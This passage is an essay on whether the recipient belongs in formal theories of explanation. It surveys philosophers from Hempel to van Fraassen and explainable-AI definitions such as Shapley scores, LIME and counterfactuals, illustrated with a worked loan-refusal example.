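# The recipient in formal theories of explanation, and why explainable AI usually leaves it out

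## What an explanation relates, and to whom

An explanation answers a question, usually about why something is so, and somebody gives it to somebody else. Explainable AI is the part of computer science that tries to answer such questions about the outputs of AI systems, such as why a program marked a scan as suspicious or turned down a loan. Most of the field's formal definitions describe how to compute an explanation from a model, an input and some data. They have no term for the person who will read it, although what explains a fact to one person may not explain it to another.

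*Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith, 2020) gives an example in which two people need different explanations of the same fact. Mary, Bob and Tom share a house. While Tom is away, Mary and Bob find a hole in the roof. It rains that night, before the hole is repaired, and in the morning the floor is wet. Bob slept in a room without windows and did not notice the rain. Tom, just back from his trip, noticed the rain but has not been told about the hole. Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole.

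Both answers are true, but if Mary had swapped them, neither man would have learned anything, because Bob had helped find the hole and Tom already knew about the rain. She avoids this through theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to other people, which Shvo and colleagues build into a logic of belief revision. She could also have told both men both facts. This is a fair objection to tailoring explanations when there are only two facts to report, but it weakens as the number of facts grows.

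Philosophers call the wet floor the *explanandum*, the fact that needs explaining, and the rain or the hole that Mary cites the *explanans*. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim used these terms for the sentences of a logical argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they required the explanans to consist of true sentences, include a law of nature and entail the explanandum. None of these conditions involves a hearer. Mary is the *explainer*, and Bob and Tom are *explainees*. Other authors call an explainee the addressee, audience, listener, observer or user.

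In software, the explainer can be separate from the system whose behaviour it explains. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, imagine a coffee machine in a smart home, where a phone app is the explainer, the machine is the explanandum, and the explainee may be the owner, a maintenance worker or a developer. They also compare four earlier definitions of explanation from software engineering, all of which name a recipient. They define an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of the explanandum, in a context and with a goal. This person represents a target group and has its typical background knowledge and processing capabilities. Prose definitions like these mention the explainee, but the word "understanding" doesn't specify what the explainee believes beforehand or what would count as having understood, and both are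 needed to calculate with a definition.

### Product and act

In English, "explanation" can mean a *product* or an *act*. The list of scores that a program prints for the inputs behind a decision is a product, a set of statements or numbers that one can store, copy and check. A clerk who goes through the decision with an applicant is performing an act.

*The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (Craver 2014) distinguishes four uses of the verb "explain". Potochnik's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates most of them with salt that lies undissolved at the bottom of a beaker. The saturation of the water explains the salt in the sense that a state of the world is responsible for it. A solubility graph explains the salt by representing what is responsible, and a chemist explains it to an audience. In Craver's remaining use, the verb applies to the mental model of someone who understands. Craver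 tests for a difference in sense by joining two subjects under one verb. "The chemist and the saturation point explain the salt" sounds wrong, which suggests that they explain it in different senses.

The difference matters when an explanation fails. Craver imagines a lecturer, Jon, who teaches a class how nerve cells fire. Jon might teach, clearly and successfully, that black holes inside the cell produce the electrical pulse. He might give an accurate lecture that leaves the students lost because it presupposes things they never learned. Or the lecture might be accurate and well pitched, but the students are distracted. Comparing the lecture notes with a neuron would reveal the error about black holes, but finding the gap in the students' background requires knowing something about the students. Researchers in explainable AI use *faithfulness* to mean agreement between an explanation and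 what the model really does, and they can measure it without knowing anything about the recipient.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophy and psychology offer the field, divides explaining into two processes. In the cognitive process, someone works out the causes of an event and selects a few of them. The social process transfers knowledge to the explainee. A formal theory can most easily take account of the recipient when causes are selected. Mary chose the rain as her explanation with Bob in mind before she spoke, and a method could likewise select causes to suit a recipient without modelling any conversation.

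Accounts of the social process differ in how much they require of the explainee. For the philosopher Peter Achinstein, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* presents him, to explain is to say something with the intention of making the answer to a question understandable. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) requires far more of the explainee, who builds the explanans together with the explainer, each monitoring and helping the other. In *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying the methods of explainable AI, an analyst gives an account to a recipient who reads it through a different framework and so may take a different meaning from the one intended. Much of the mathematics on the subject deals with a simpler case, in which the explainer sends one message and the explainee takes it in.

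### What a model of the explainee can contain

A formal theory can only use a description of the recipient, and theories include quite different things in that description.

Most of these theories start with the recipient's beliefs. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines explanation relative to what an agent knows, and uses an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in which someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A person who knows that he spent years in asbestos manufacturing needs to hear how asbestos fibres relate to cancer, while a person who knows about asbestos but not his job needs to hear about the job. The missing information can therefore be a particular fact or a general mechanism. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) represents these separately, by giving an addressee a set of beliefs about the situation and a model of the system. The addressee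 needs an explanation when its beliefs and model together fail to account for what it observes.

A why-question can imply an unstated alternative. In Miller's example, someone who asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may wonder why she did not leave it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Michael did not open it for her. Miller calls what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. "She was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but it does not answer the question if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Bas van Fraassen made the contrast part of what an explanation is.

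Even when the foil is fixed, what counts as a good explanation depends on the asker's goals. Potochnik asks why vampire bats, which share blood with group members who came home hungry, share selectively instead of not sharing. One biologist wants to know what advantage sharing gave the bats under natural selection. Another wants to know how the habit passes from one generation to the next, which the first biologist's answer doesn't explain. Goals may also be practical. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who asks why the power is out generally wants it back on, so a reply in terms of Maxwell's equations would be true but irrelevant. The goal also determines how deep an understanding the asker needs. Buschmeier and colleagues discuss a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles". A student who wants the song to start at 77 needs only a shallow understanding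 of the program, but one who wants to fix the ungrammatical line "1 bottles" has to understand how the loop works.

Two people with the same beliefs and goals can differ in reasoning power. Standard logics of belief assume that an agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a defect called logical omniscience. Shvo and colleagues' definition also allows for agents who are not logically omniscient. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes people who form the wrong beliefs from people who have the right beliefs but choose badly. An explanation can help either group even if it adds no direct information about the state of the world, for instance by letting them check whether to trust a prediction.

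Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. They separate a claim from the evidence for it, so one explanation can serve people with different training. For example, a patient can follow the claim that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by keeping the heart rate down, and a pharmacologist can check the trials behind it. On this view, a bare list of feature scores is not yet an explanation because it makes no claim about what the model does, though it may be evidence for one.

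Shvo and colleagues give each agent an order of preference over explanations, which matters when several would work. The explainer's order may differ from the explainee's. People may prefer the explanation with the fewest parts, or the one that least disturbs their existing beliefs. For example, Bob will more readily accept that it rained than that Alan Turing came by in the night and spilled water everywhere, although either would explain the wet floor.

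### A refused loan

A lender checks every application for three flags: low income, a recorded default on an earlier debt, and an address that does not match the records. It refuses anyone with at least two of them. Each flag occurs independently with probability 0.2. The probability of exactly two flags is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and the probability of all three is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the lender refuses 10.4% of applicants.

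A lender refuses an application from Ana, who has a low income, a recorded default and a matching address. Ana knows the rule and knows that her income is low, but she does not know whether her file shows a default or an address mismatch. Ben, a clerk at the lender, knows the rule and has seen the default, but he has not seen the entries for her income or address.

A *structural causal model* states how each variable gets its value from others. Write *I*, *D* and *M* for the income, default and mismatch flags and *R* for refusal, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The lender's rule is then

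$$R = 1 \text{ if } I + D + M \geq 2, \text{ and } R = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Halpern and Pearl read such an equation as a mechanism that works in one direction. Removing the default from Ana's file and changing nothing else gives *R* = 0, so the lender no longer refuses her. If a manager overrules the refusal, *R* is also 0, but the default stays on her file.

An *epistemic state* is what someone takes to be possible, together with how probable each possibility seems to that person. With the flags in the order (*I*, *D*, *M*), the cases Ana considers possible before the lender replies are

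$$\{(1,0,0),\ (1,0,1),\ (1,1,0),\ (1,1,1)\},$$

each with its own probability. Ben's list has the four cases with a 1 in the middle. A letter that reports the refusal and nothing else strikes out (1,0,0) for Ana and (0,1,0) for Ben.

*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising the probabilities when news like this arrives. The new probability of a hypothesis *h*, given evidence *e*, is

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}.$$

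A hypothesis *h* becomes more probable in light of evidence *e* when *e* is more likely if *h* is true than it is overall. For Ana, *h* might be that she has a default on file, and *e* that she was refused.

*Expected utility* brings in what a person wants. A utility function *u* assigns a number to each pair of an action *a* and a state of the world *s*, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each state is:

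$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a, s).$$

Ana could dispute a default, correct an address or wait until she earns more, and the best choice depends on flags she cannot see. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) scores an explanation by the listener's expected utility after hearing it, minus their expected utility without it. A negative score means that giving no explanation would have been better.

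Low income and a recorded default are together enough for a refusal, whoever asks. Ana already knows about the income and Ben about the default, so Mary would presumably tell each of them the other fact. Sending both facts to both people would also work, and with only three flags it would waste little of their time. But once Ana has the letter, she can work out that at least one more flag counted against her, though not which one. She may also care less about the reason than about what to do before she applies again, while Ben may want only a line for the file that his supervisor will accept.

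## Does the recipient belong in a theory of explanation?

Philosophers of explanation agree that Ana and Ben should hear different things about the same refusal, but they disagree about what this implies for the definition of explanation. The dispute is hard to follow because people on both sides conflate three claims.

The most modest claim, about *selection*, is that the same facts explain the refusal for everybody and the recipient affects only which of them are worth mentioning. Ana's low income and her default both explain why the lender refused her, and a clerk who writes to her picks the default because Ana already knows about her income. Another claim, about *success*, is that how well the clerk has explained the refusal depends on what Ana can understand. A letter that cites "adverse bureau data, code 14" can therefore state the right fact and still fail. The strongest claim, about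 *constitution*, is that who asks, and why, helps determine what counts as an explanation. If that is right, "your income is low" may be no explanation at all for Ana, though "her income is low" is one for Ben.

Someone who thinks the recipient only affects which explanations are selected can define explanations without a recipient, compute them all, and then filter them for each recipient. But if the recipient partly constitutes an explanation, that definition picks out only the material from which people make explanations, and the filter is part of what defines an explanation.

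### Explanations without an audience

Hempel left the recipient out on purpose. The exclusion rests on the philosopher Charles Morris's division of the study of language into syntax, which deals with expressions alone, semantics, which deals with their relation to the world, and pragmatics, which deals with their relation to the people who use them. Van Fraassen illustrates the division in *The Scientific Image* (1980) with the name "Cicero". The name has six letters, which is a matter of syntax. It denotes Cicero, which is a matter of semantics, and Cicero liked it better than "Tully", which is a matter of pragmatics.

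In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel granted that people often use "explain" pragmatically, so that an account explains something to one person but not to another. He compared "explain" with "proof". An argument may convince one mathematician and confuse another, but its validity does not depend on who reads it. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that was also independent of the audience.

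The comparison fits only half of what Hempel said about explanation. He also held that an explanation gives us understanding by showing that an event was to be expected. Potochnik objects that nothing guarantees that a deduction from laws will give anyone understanding. Wesley Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, found two ideas of explanation in Hempel's essay. Near the beginning, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected, and at the end it means fitting the event into a pattern of laws. An improbable event can fit the laws without being expected. For example, physicists know the laws that govern the decay of an atom, but the decay of a particular atom may still be very unlikely. The philosopher Peter Railton kept the laws and dropped the expectation, which was the last part of the theory that implied a person doing the expecting.

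Railton replaced Hempel's argument with an *ideal explanatory text*, a complete account of why something happened, with all the relevant laws and circumstances. Nobody ever writes one out, but a statement is explanatory to the degree that it carries information about this text. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) quotes Railton's test for whether a statement carries such information. It does if it would help readers who know the language of the text, but not its contents, answer questions about those contents.

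For the loan, the ideal text consists of the lender's rule and the values of Ana's three flags. "Ana's income is low" passes Railton's test because a reader who knew nothing about the text would learn the value of one flag from it, although Ana herself would learn nothing. The test therefore does include a reader, but always one who knows nothing about the text. Railton left to the pragmatics of explanation the question of whether people in a given situation would regard a statement as informative.

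David Lewis reached a similar position in *Causal Explanation* (1986), where he held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. No one could recount all of that history, so people give different parts of it, in more or less detail, to different audiences. Lewis used "the whole explanation" only for the most complete true proposition about an event's causal history, which doesn't depend on an audience. He thought speakers choose what to include in an explanation in the same way they choose what to say in any conversation.

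In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens holds that what explains a phenomenon is a set of causal facts, and that the explanations people give each other are attempts to convey some of them. He allows that a philosopher may occasionally study the conventions of communication, as an astronomer might study how the atmosphere distorts starlight to see the stars better. Carl Craver, who distinguished the four uses of "explain", also treats questions about audiences as "downstream" of the question of what explains what, and Potochnik reports that in conversation he has consigned them to "the dustbin of pragmatics".

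All of these authors can accept selection, and nothing they say rules out success, but they reject constitution. Their position has an obvious strength, because an audience can be satisfied with a falsehood. If the clerk told Ana that the lender refused her over an address mismatch, she might find the answer plausible and stop asking, but it would not explain the refusal. But the astronomy comparison assumes the point in dispute. A star exists whether or not anyone looks at it, and Strevens's opponents deny that this kind of independence holds for explanations.

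### Questions and the people who ask them

Sylvain Bromberger started from the person who asks. In papers from the 1960s, he described a kind of ignorance in which someone believes that a question has a right answer but can't think of any answer that is free of decisive objections. An explanation gets the person out of this predicament. Whether a question puzzles someone therefore depends on that person, but *Why-Questions* (1966) defines a correct answer in terms of laws, without mentioning the asker.

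Van Fraassen took the analysis of questions further. He represents a why-question as a triple,

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle.$$

Here *P<sub>k</sub>* is the *topic*, the fact the asker wants explained. *X* is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic, as when Ana asks why the lender refused her instead of approving her. *R* is the *relevance relation*, which specifies what sort of reason the asker wants. In van Fraassen's example, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This reply is impudent if the father wanted to know whether they were expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, it is the answer he needs.

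A direct answer has the form "*P<sub>k</sub>*, in contrast to the rest of *X*, because *A*". Someone who gives this answer asserts that the topic *P<sub>k</sub>* is true, that the other members of the contrast class *X* are false, and that *A* is true. The word "because" adds only that *A* stands in the relation *R* to the topic and the contrast class.

Let *K* be the theories and facts that the people in the conversation accept. A question arises only if *K* implies that the topic is true and the alternatives false, and does not imply that the question has no answer. Van Fraassen applies this to an old puzzle about paresis, a disease that affects a small proportion of people with untreated syphilis. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis when his brothers do not, his syphilis is a good answer. If she asks why he has it when the other members of his country club do not, and they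 all have untreated syphilis too, there is no medical answer, and one should reject the question.

Van Fraassen grades an answer by how probable it is, how far it favours the topic over the alternatives, and how it compares with other available answers. Everyone in the conversation already knows that the lender refused Ana, so for them the refusal has probability 1 and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen therefore applies the favouring test with only a part of the background, *K(Q)*, that does not imply the topic.

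Suppose that *K(Q)* for Ana contains the lender's rule, the probabilities of the flags and her low income. The probability of a refusal is then the probability of at least one more flag, 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Adding the default raises it to 1, which earns the highest mark, while repeating that her income is low leaves it at 0.36. If *K(Q)* for Ben contains the default instead of the income, the marks are reversed. So the test can favour a different fact for each of them, but only because their *K(Q)*s contain different facts. If *K(Q)* contained neither flag, the income and the default would score the same, since each would raise the probability of refusal from 0.104 to 0.36. Van Fraassen had no rule for choosing *K(Q)* and left the choice to context, adding that other theories of explanation needed a similar choice and had no rule for it either.

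An answer can favour the topic even while making it less probable. In one of van Fraassen's examples, the topic is one of a thousand alternatives, and it and nine others are initially the most probable, at 0.099 each. The answer lowers the topic's probability to 0.090 but leaves it well ahead of the other 999 alternatives, which are each at about 0.001.

### The tower and the shadow

Hempel's theory had trouble with the direction of explanation. Given the height of a tower and the position of the sun, one can deduce the length of the tower's shadow, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but hardly anyone would say that the shadow explains the height. Van Fraassen thought the asymmetry comes from what askers usually want, so he wrote a story in which the shadow does explain the tower's height.

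Van Fraassen tells a story in which, he argues, a tower's shadow explains its height. A guest at a French country house complains that the shadow spoils the terrace at teatime. His host, the Chevalier, says that he built the tower in 1930 to mark where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old. That night a housemaid tells the guest that the Chevalier actually built it where he had killed a maid he loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be tall enough for its shadow to reach that far.

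Philip Kitcher replied that the Chevalier's intention, not the shadow, explains the tower's height. This seems right, because the tower would have been just as high if clouds had hidden the sun every evening since 1930 and it had never cast a shadow on the terrace at sunset. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani 2016) defends van Fraassen but concedes that the story does not solve the problem as it arose for Hempel. The guest's curiosity has shifted from the tower's effects to its builder's motives, and an author who accepts only selection can describe that shift too.

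Van Fraassen argued more directly that the recipient is part of what constitutes an explanation. He denied that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of everything, of which we grasp only parts. A being with no particular interests, he thought, would have no why-questions, and its knowledge would contain the answer to any question we might ask without being an explanation of anything. He compared explanations to neighbours, since a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. On his view, explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, and earlier philosophers went wrong by leaving out the context.

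Van Fraassen also argued that explanations from different points of view do not add up to one larger explanation, using an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician may give haemorrhage as the cause of death, while a carriage-builder may blame a defective brake and a town planner may blame the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen said that nobody can take the last two views at once, because the planner takes the brakes as given and imagines the shrubs away, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubs as given and imagines better brakes.

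This shows less than he wanted. Someone who knew enough could say both that the victim would have lived if the brakes had been sound and that the victim would have lived if the planners had cut the shrubs. The same loan equation implies that Ana would have been approved without the default and that she would have been approved with a higher income. The two statements in each pair suppose different changes, but both are true, and Lewis could include both in his whole explanation.

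Van Fraassen's triple also leaves out the recipient, whether Ana or Ben. They matter because their situations determine what *X* and *R* are and what *K* contains. Once these are written down, someone can evaluate an answer without knowing who asked. Hempel's successors can therefore say that a theory of explanation begins once the question is complete.

### Explaining as something people do

Peter Achinstein starts with the act of explaining, which he defines by the explainer's intention to make something understandable. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), he adds that the explainer must intend to do this by getting the audience to know that what they are told is a correct answer. An explanation, as the product of this act, is then a proposition paired with this kind of act. The same sentence can also be used for other acts. For example, a clerk can say "you have a default on file" to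 explain a refusal or to scold the applicant.

Achinstein's condition concerns what the explainer intends, so a lecturer whom nobody in the class understands has still explained the subject, though badly. Whether an explanation is good depends on both the explainer and the audience, which is the clearest form of the claim about success. Achinstein also partly supports the claim about constitution, because on his account a proposition becomes an explanation only when someone offers it to someone in order to make something understandable. But he need not say that the audience determines what is true or what caused what.

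Potochnik goes further and argues that the audience helps determine which facts explain. In her example, two biologists ask why vampire bats share blood selectively. They have the same fact and the same contrast in mind but need different answers. Lewis would say each receives part of a larger explanation. Potochnik thinks the combined account would be worse for both, and not only because it is longer. If a biologist asks about natural selection, details of inheritance would wrongly suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats inherit the habit.

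For Potochnik, the biologists' interests decide which dependence is in focus. They do not change the facts or decide whether explanation is a matter of causes, laws or something else. Her argument is not conclusive, because a combined account could state which part answers which question and so avoid suggesting a false dependence. She postpones a full defence of the point, and without it her example gives strong support to selection and weaker support to constitution.

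### How any truth could explain any other

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, criticized van Fraassen's relevance relation, *R*. They thought he gave a good account of how context affects requests for explanation. But they argued that context alone is not enough for a theory of explanation, because his definition puts no limit on what *R* can be.

In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, and any set of pairs will do. Let *B* be the fact that the lender refused Ana, and let *A* be any other truth, for instance that her file arrived on a Tuesday. Take the contrast class *X* to be *B* and its negation. Now define a relation that holds in one case only:

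$$R = \{\langle A, \langle B, X \rangle \rangle\}.$$

The question ⟨*B*, *X*, *R*⟩ meets all of van Fraassen's conditions. The people involved know that the lender refused Ana, so the topic is true and the alternative is false. Nothing they know implies that *A* is false. Since *A* is the only proposition that bears *R* to the topic, the only direct answer is that the lender refused Ana because her file arrived on a Tuesday.

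This answer might get a low grade as it stands, because arriving on a Tuesday does not make a refusal more likely. But a longer version can get full marks on all of van Fraassen's criteria. We can replace *A* with the statement that the file arrived on a Tuesday, and that either it did not arrive on a Tuesday or the lender refused Ana. Both halves are true. Together they imply the refusal, and neither half implies it alone, so the Tuesday is now an indispensable part of the answer. The longer statement is certain and favours the topic as strongly as possible, and if *R* holds only for this statement, it has no rivals.

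In Salmon's better-known example, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than on another day that year or not that year at all, and the relevance relation is astral influence. The answer combines a true description of the stars and planets at Kennedy's birth with an astrological theory that makes his death on that day close to certain. This answer also gets the highest possible score.

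The natural repair is to require that *R* be a genuine relevance relation. Salmon thought this demand was right but very hard to meet, and his examples show that theories without a recipient face it too. Relevance cannot just be deducibility. We can deduce that Horace is bald from the premises that he is on the Greenbury School Board and that everyone on the board is bald, but these premises do not explain his baldness. Adding laws of nature is not enough either, because the laws of optics let us deduce the tower's height from its shadow. So Kitcher and Salmon's objection shows that the asker's interests cannot replace an account of relevance, but it does not by itself favour leaving the recipient out.

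### What the replies give up

Lloyd and Anderson, who follow the philosopher Alan Richardson, reply that van Fraassen did limit the relation. He wrote that only scientifically relevant factors can be relevant to an explanation, and that context determines which of these factors are. Astral influence is not part of twentieth-century science, so one should reject the question about Kennedy. The relation made up for the Tuesday is not part of it either.

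Cani makes the same reply but adds that a question based on astrology could not arise where nobody accepts astrology. It could under van Fraassen's definition, because everyone accepts that Kennedy died on that day and no other, and the positions of the planets at his birth are a matter of record. Lloyd and Anderson are more careful, and allow that a question can arise and still not deserve a direct answer as a request for a *scientific* explanation. The limit on *R* then has to be a further condition. Van Fraassen stated it in his discussion but left it out of his formal definition, so Kitcher and Salmon's objection stands as a criticism of the definition.

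This condition greatly reduces the asker's influence. Accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and the asker's interests determine which of those to select. This is close to Lewis's idea of selection, except that the options come from accepted science instead of causal history. Potochnik also places van Fraassen nearer to the traditional view than his language suggests, since on her reading the audience only determines which kind of dependence in the world is explanatory.

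The remaining difference is that accepted science varies from one community to another. Lloyd and Anderson imagine Bill asking why only one person in a group developed lung cancer, and wanting an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane accepts a theory on which smoking matters, and answers that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick believes that smoking is irrelevant because a tarot reader told him so. This does not entitle him to reject the question, so he should say that he does not know. He could reject the question if he held, on good grounds, a scientific theory that ruled smoking out. Cani likewise accepts that astrological explanations would be legitimate in a community whose accepted science included astrology.

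Kitcher and Salmon wanted an objective explanatory relation that does not depend on what a community believes. Lloyd and Anderson answer that nobody can consult such a relation directly. Salmon, too, has to rely on current theories to judge what is relevant, so both sides will accept, reject and grade the same explanations. This is persuasive as a description of how scientists behave, but it does not settle whether a community with a false theory has explanations or only believes it has them.

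With software, this difference can matter in practice. Suppose everyone at the lender wrongly believed that the program also counts the applicant's age. An answer citing Ana's age would fit their theory but be wrong about the program, as an engineer could show by rerunning her application with a different age. So a limit on relevance is safer if it comes from the program rather than from its users' beliefs. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* sets such a limit by letting "because" introduce only events that in fact contributed to the outcome, and the theory of conversation supplies any further limits.

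### The same dispute over AI

Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher defend the traditional side in *What Is Interpretability?* (2021). They apply four existing accounts of explanation, including Hempel's, to neural networks and conclude that people can explain a network's output in the same ways as any other phenomenon. In their view, complexity does not prevent this, because an explanation that nobody can follow is still an explanation, just as a ten-thousand-page proof is still a proof. They say people usually lack *interpretation*, which they define as a process that turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

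No scientist would ever possess Railton's ideal text. The owner of a neural network can come much closer by printing every parameter and every step of the calculation that led from an application to a refusal. Erasmus and colleagues can call this printout an explanation and say that explainable AI's task is to interpret it. Both they and the pragmatists want Ana to receive something other than the printout, so their disagreement is partly about words.

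Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that researchers cannot say what explanations of AI are for until they can explain what it means for someone to understand a model or a decision. He also thinks that focusing on understanding lets them relax the requirement that an explanation be true, which he considers impossible to meet for many machine learning models. He favours simpler models that approximate the original.

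The loan example shows how a simplified explanation can mislead. Suppose someone tells Ana that the lender refuses people who have both a low income and a default. This rule agrees with the real one for 93.6% of applicants, including Ana, but it omits addresses. If she cleared the default and then moved house without updating her records, she would expect an approval and get another refusal. Whether the simplification is acceptable depends on what she plans to do, which supports Páez's concern with the recipient. But to find the error, one has to compare the simplified rule with the real one.

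Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson's *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022) comes closest to treating the recipient as part of what makes something an explanation. They define explainability relative to an audience, a context and a purpose, and apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover. They see it as an advantage that the definition exposes disagreements about purpose. Two people who argue over whether such a model is explainable may really disagree about what doctors or families should be able to do with the explanation.

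Oliver Buchholz, in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asks what someone wants to explain, to whom and with what goal, and judges a method by whether it is a suitable means to that end. One can accept this without believing that the recipient partly constitutes an explanation. Even if the facts that explain why an application was refused are the same for everyone, a method that suits an engineer looking for a bug may be useless to the applicant.

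In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply van Fraassen's philosophy of science to software design. Van Fraassen held that to accept a theory is to believe that it fits everything observable, but not necessarily to believe its claims about things nobody can observe. In the same spirit, Müller and colleagues propose keeping a record for each AI model, with observations of its behaviour and a simpler, readable model that has to agree with all of them. When a new observation conflicts with the simpler model, an algorithm revises it. Müller and colleagues do not claim that the simpler model shows how the original reasons. The analogy with science is loose, since the owner of a neural network can inspect its parameters, while nobody can observe the things van Fraassen called unobservable.

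The people who need explanations enter the account when they query the record. Müller and colleagues imagine a program that estimates whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, are old enough to harvest. A farm worker might ask why it judged a batch too young and which measurements would have changed the result, and an auditor might ask whether it treats different populations consistently. The designers also consider future users when deciding how compact and readable to make the simpler model. Müller and colleagues do not regard the record as an explanation, just as van Fraassen did not count an omniscient being's knowledge as one. Railton could have read the same record as part of an ideal text, and the answers given to the worker and the auditor as information about that text.

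## What formal definitions in explainable AI take as input

A formal definition of explanation in explainable AI is usually a function, so its inputs show whether it takes the recipient into account. If the recipient is not an input, two people who ask about the same case get the same answer, whatever they already know. The most widely used definitions date from 2016 to 2018, and formal work from 2025 and 2026 largely follows the same pattern.

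### Scores for features

A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its share in a model's output. One widely used kind relies on the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide what a team earns among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the team and the output as the earnings. Let *f* be the model, *x* the case to explain and *S* a set of features. The average output that one would expect from knowing only the features in *S* is

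$$v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S].$$

Here *z* is a case drawn from a *reference distribution*, the cases against which the method compares *x*. If *F* is the set of all features, the score of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, measuring how much the expected output changes when feature *i* is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

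If the reference distribution in Ana's case is all the lender's applicants, the expected output is the probability of a refusal given the features revealed so far.

| Features revealed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 0.104 |
| Low income | 0.36 |
| Default | 0.36 |
| Matching address | 0.04 |
| Low income and default | 1 |
| Low income and matching address | 0.2 |
| Default and matching address | 0.2 |
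| All three | 1 |

Low income adds 0.256 if it comes first, 0.64 if it comes second, after the default, 0.16 if it comes second, after the matching address, and 0.8 if it comes last. Its score is the average over the six orders, about 0.485. The default gets the same score, and the matching address gets about −0.075 because it made a refusal less likely. The scores add up to 0.896, the difference between Ana's output of 1 and the average output of 0.104.

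Lundberg and Lee adapted a result from game theory to show that only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores and the average output must add up to the model's output for the case. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. All three conditions relate scores to models, so someone can check them without knowing who will read the scores.

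*LIME*, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model with a simpler one that behaves similarly near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation of a case *x* as

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The program makes altered copies of the case *x*, runs the model *f* on them and searches for a simple model *g* that gives similar outputs. The term $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much *g*'s outputs differ from *f*'s, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble *x*, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the paper's experiments, *g* is a weighted sum of at most *K* features.

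For Ana, we can use all eight combinations of the flags as copies, and divide a copy's weight by four for each flag that differs from her file. With all three features allowed, the best-fitting sum gives 0.68 each to low income and the default, and −0.32 to the matching address. These numbers differ from the Shapley values, but the features are in the same order.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, select features instead of scoring them for their own sake. They use *mutual information*, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their ideal explainer picks a set *S* of *k* features for each case so as to maximise

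$$I(X_S; Y),$$

where *Y* is the model's output and *X<sub>S</sub>* the values of the selected features. They prove that this comes down to choosing, for each case, the features from which one could best predict what the model does with it. If *k* is 2, the program picks Ana's low income and her default, which together make the refusal certain. The inputs are the model, the distribution of cases and the number *k*, although later researchers have added a term for the user.

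### Changes and guarantees

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar case that would have had a different output. Sandra Wachter and colleagues brought the idea into explainable AI in 2017, and State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, still present it through Wachter's formula:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\,\max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The original case is *x*, the desired output is *y'*, and *d* measures the distance between cases. The number $\lambda$ determines how heavily a wrong output counts against a candidate *x'*. The formula favours the case nearest to the original among those with the desired output. If distance is the number of flags that change, two approved cases are equally near to Ana's, one with a higher income and the other without the default.

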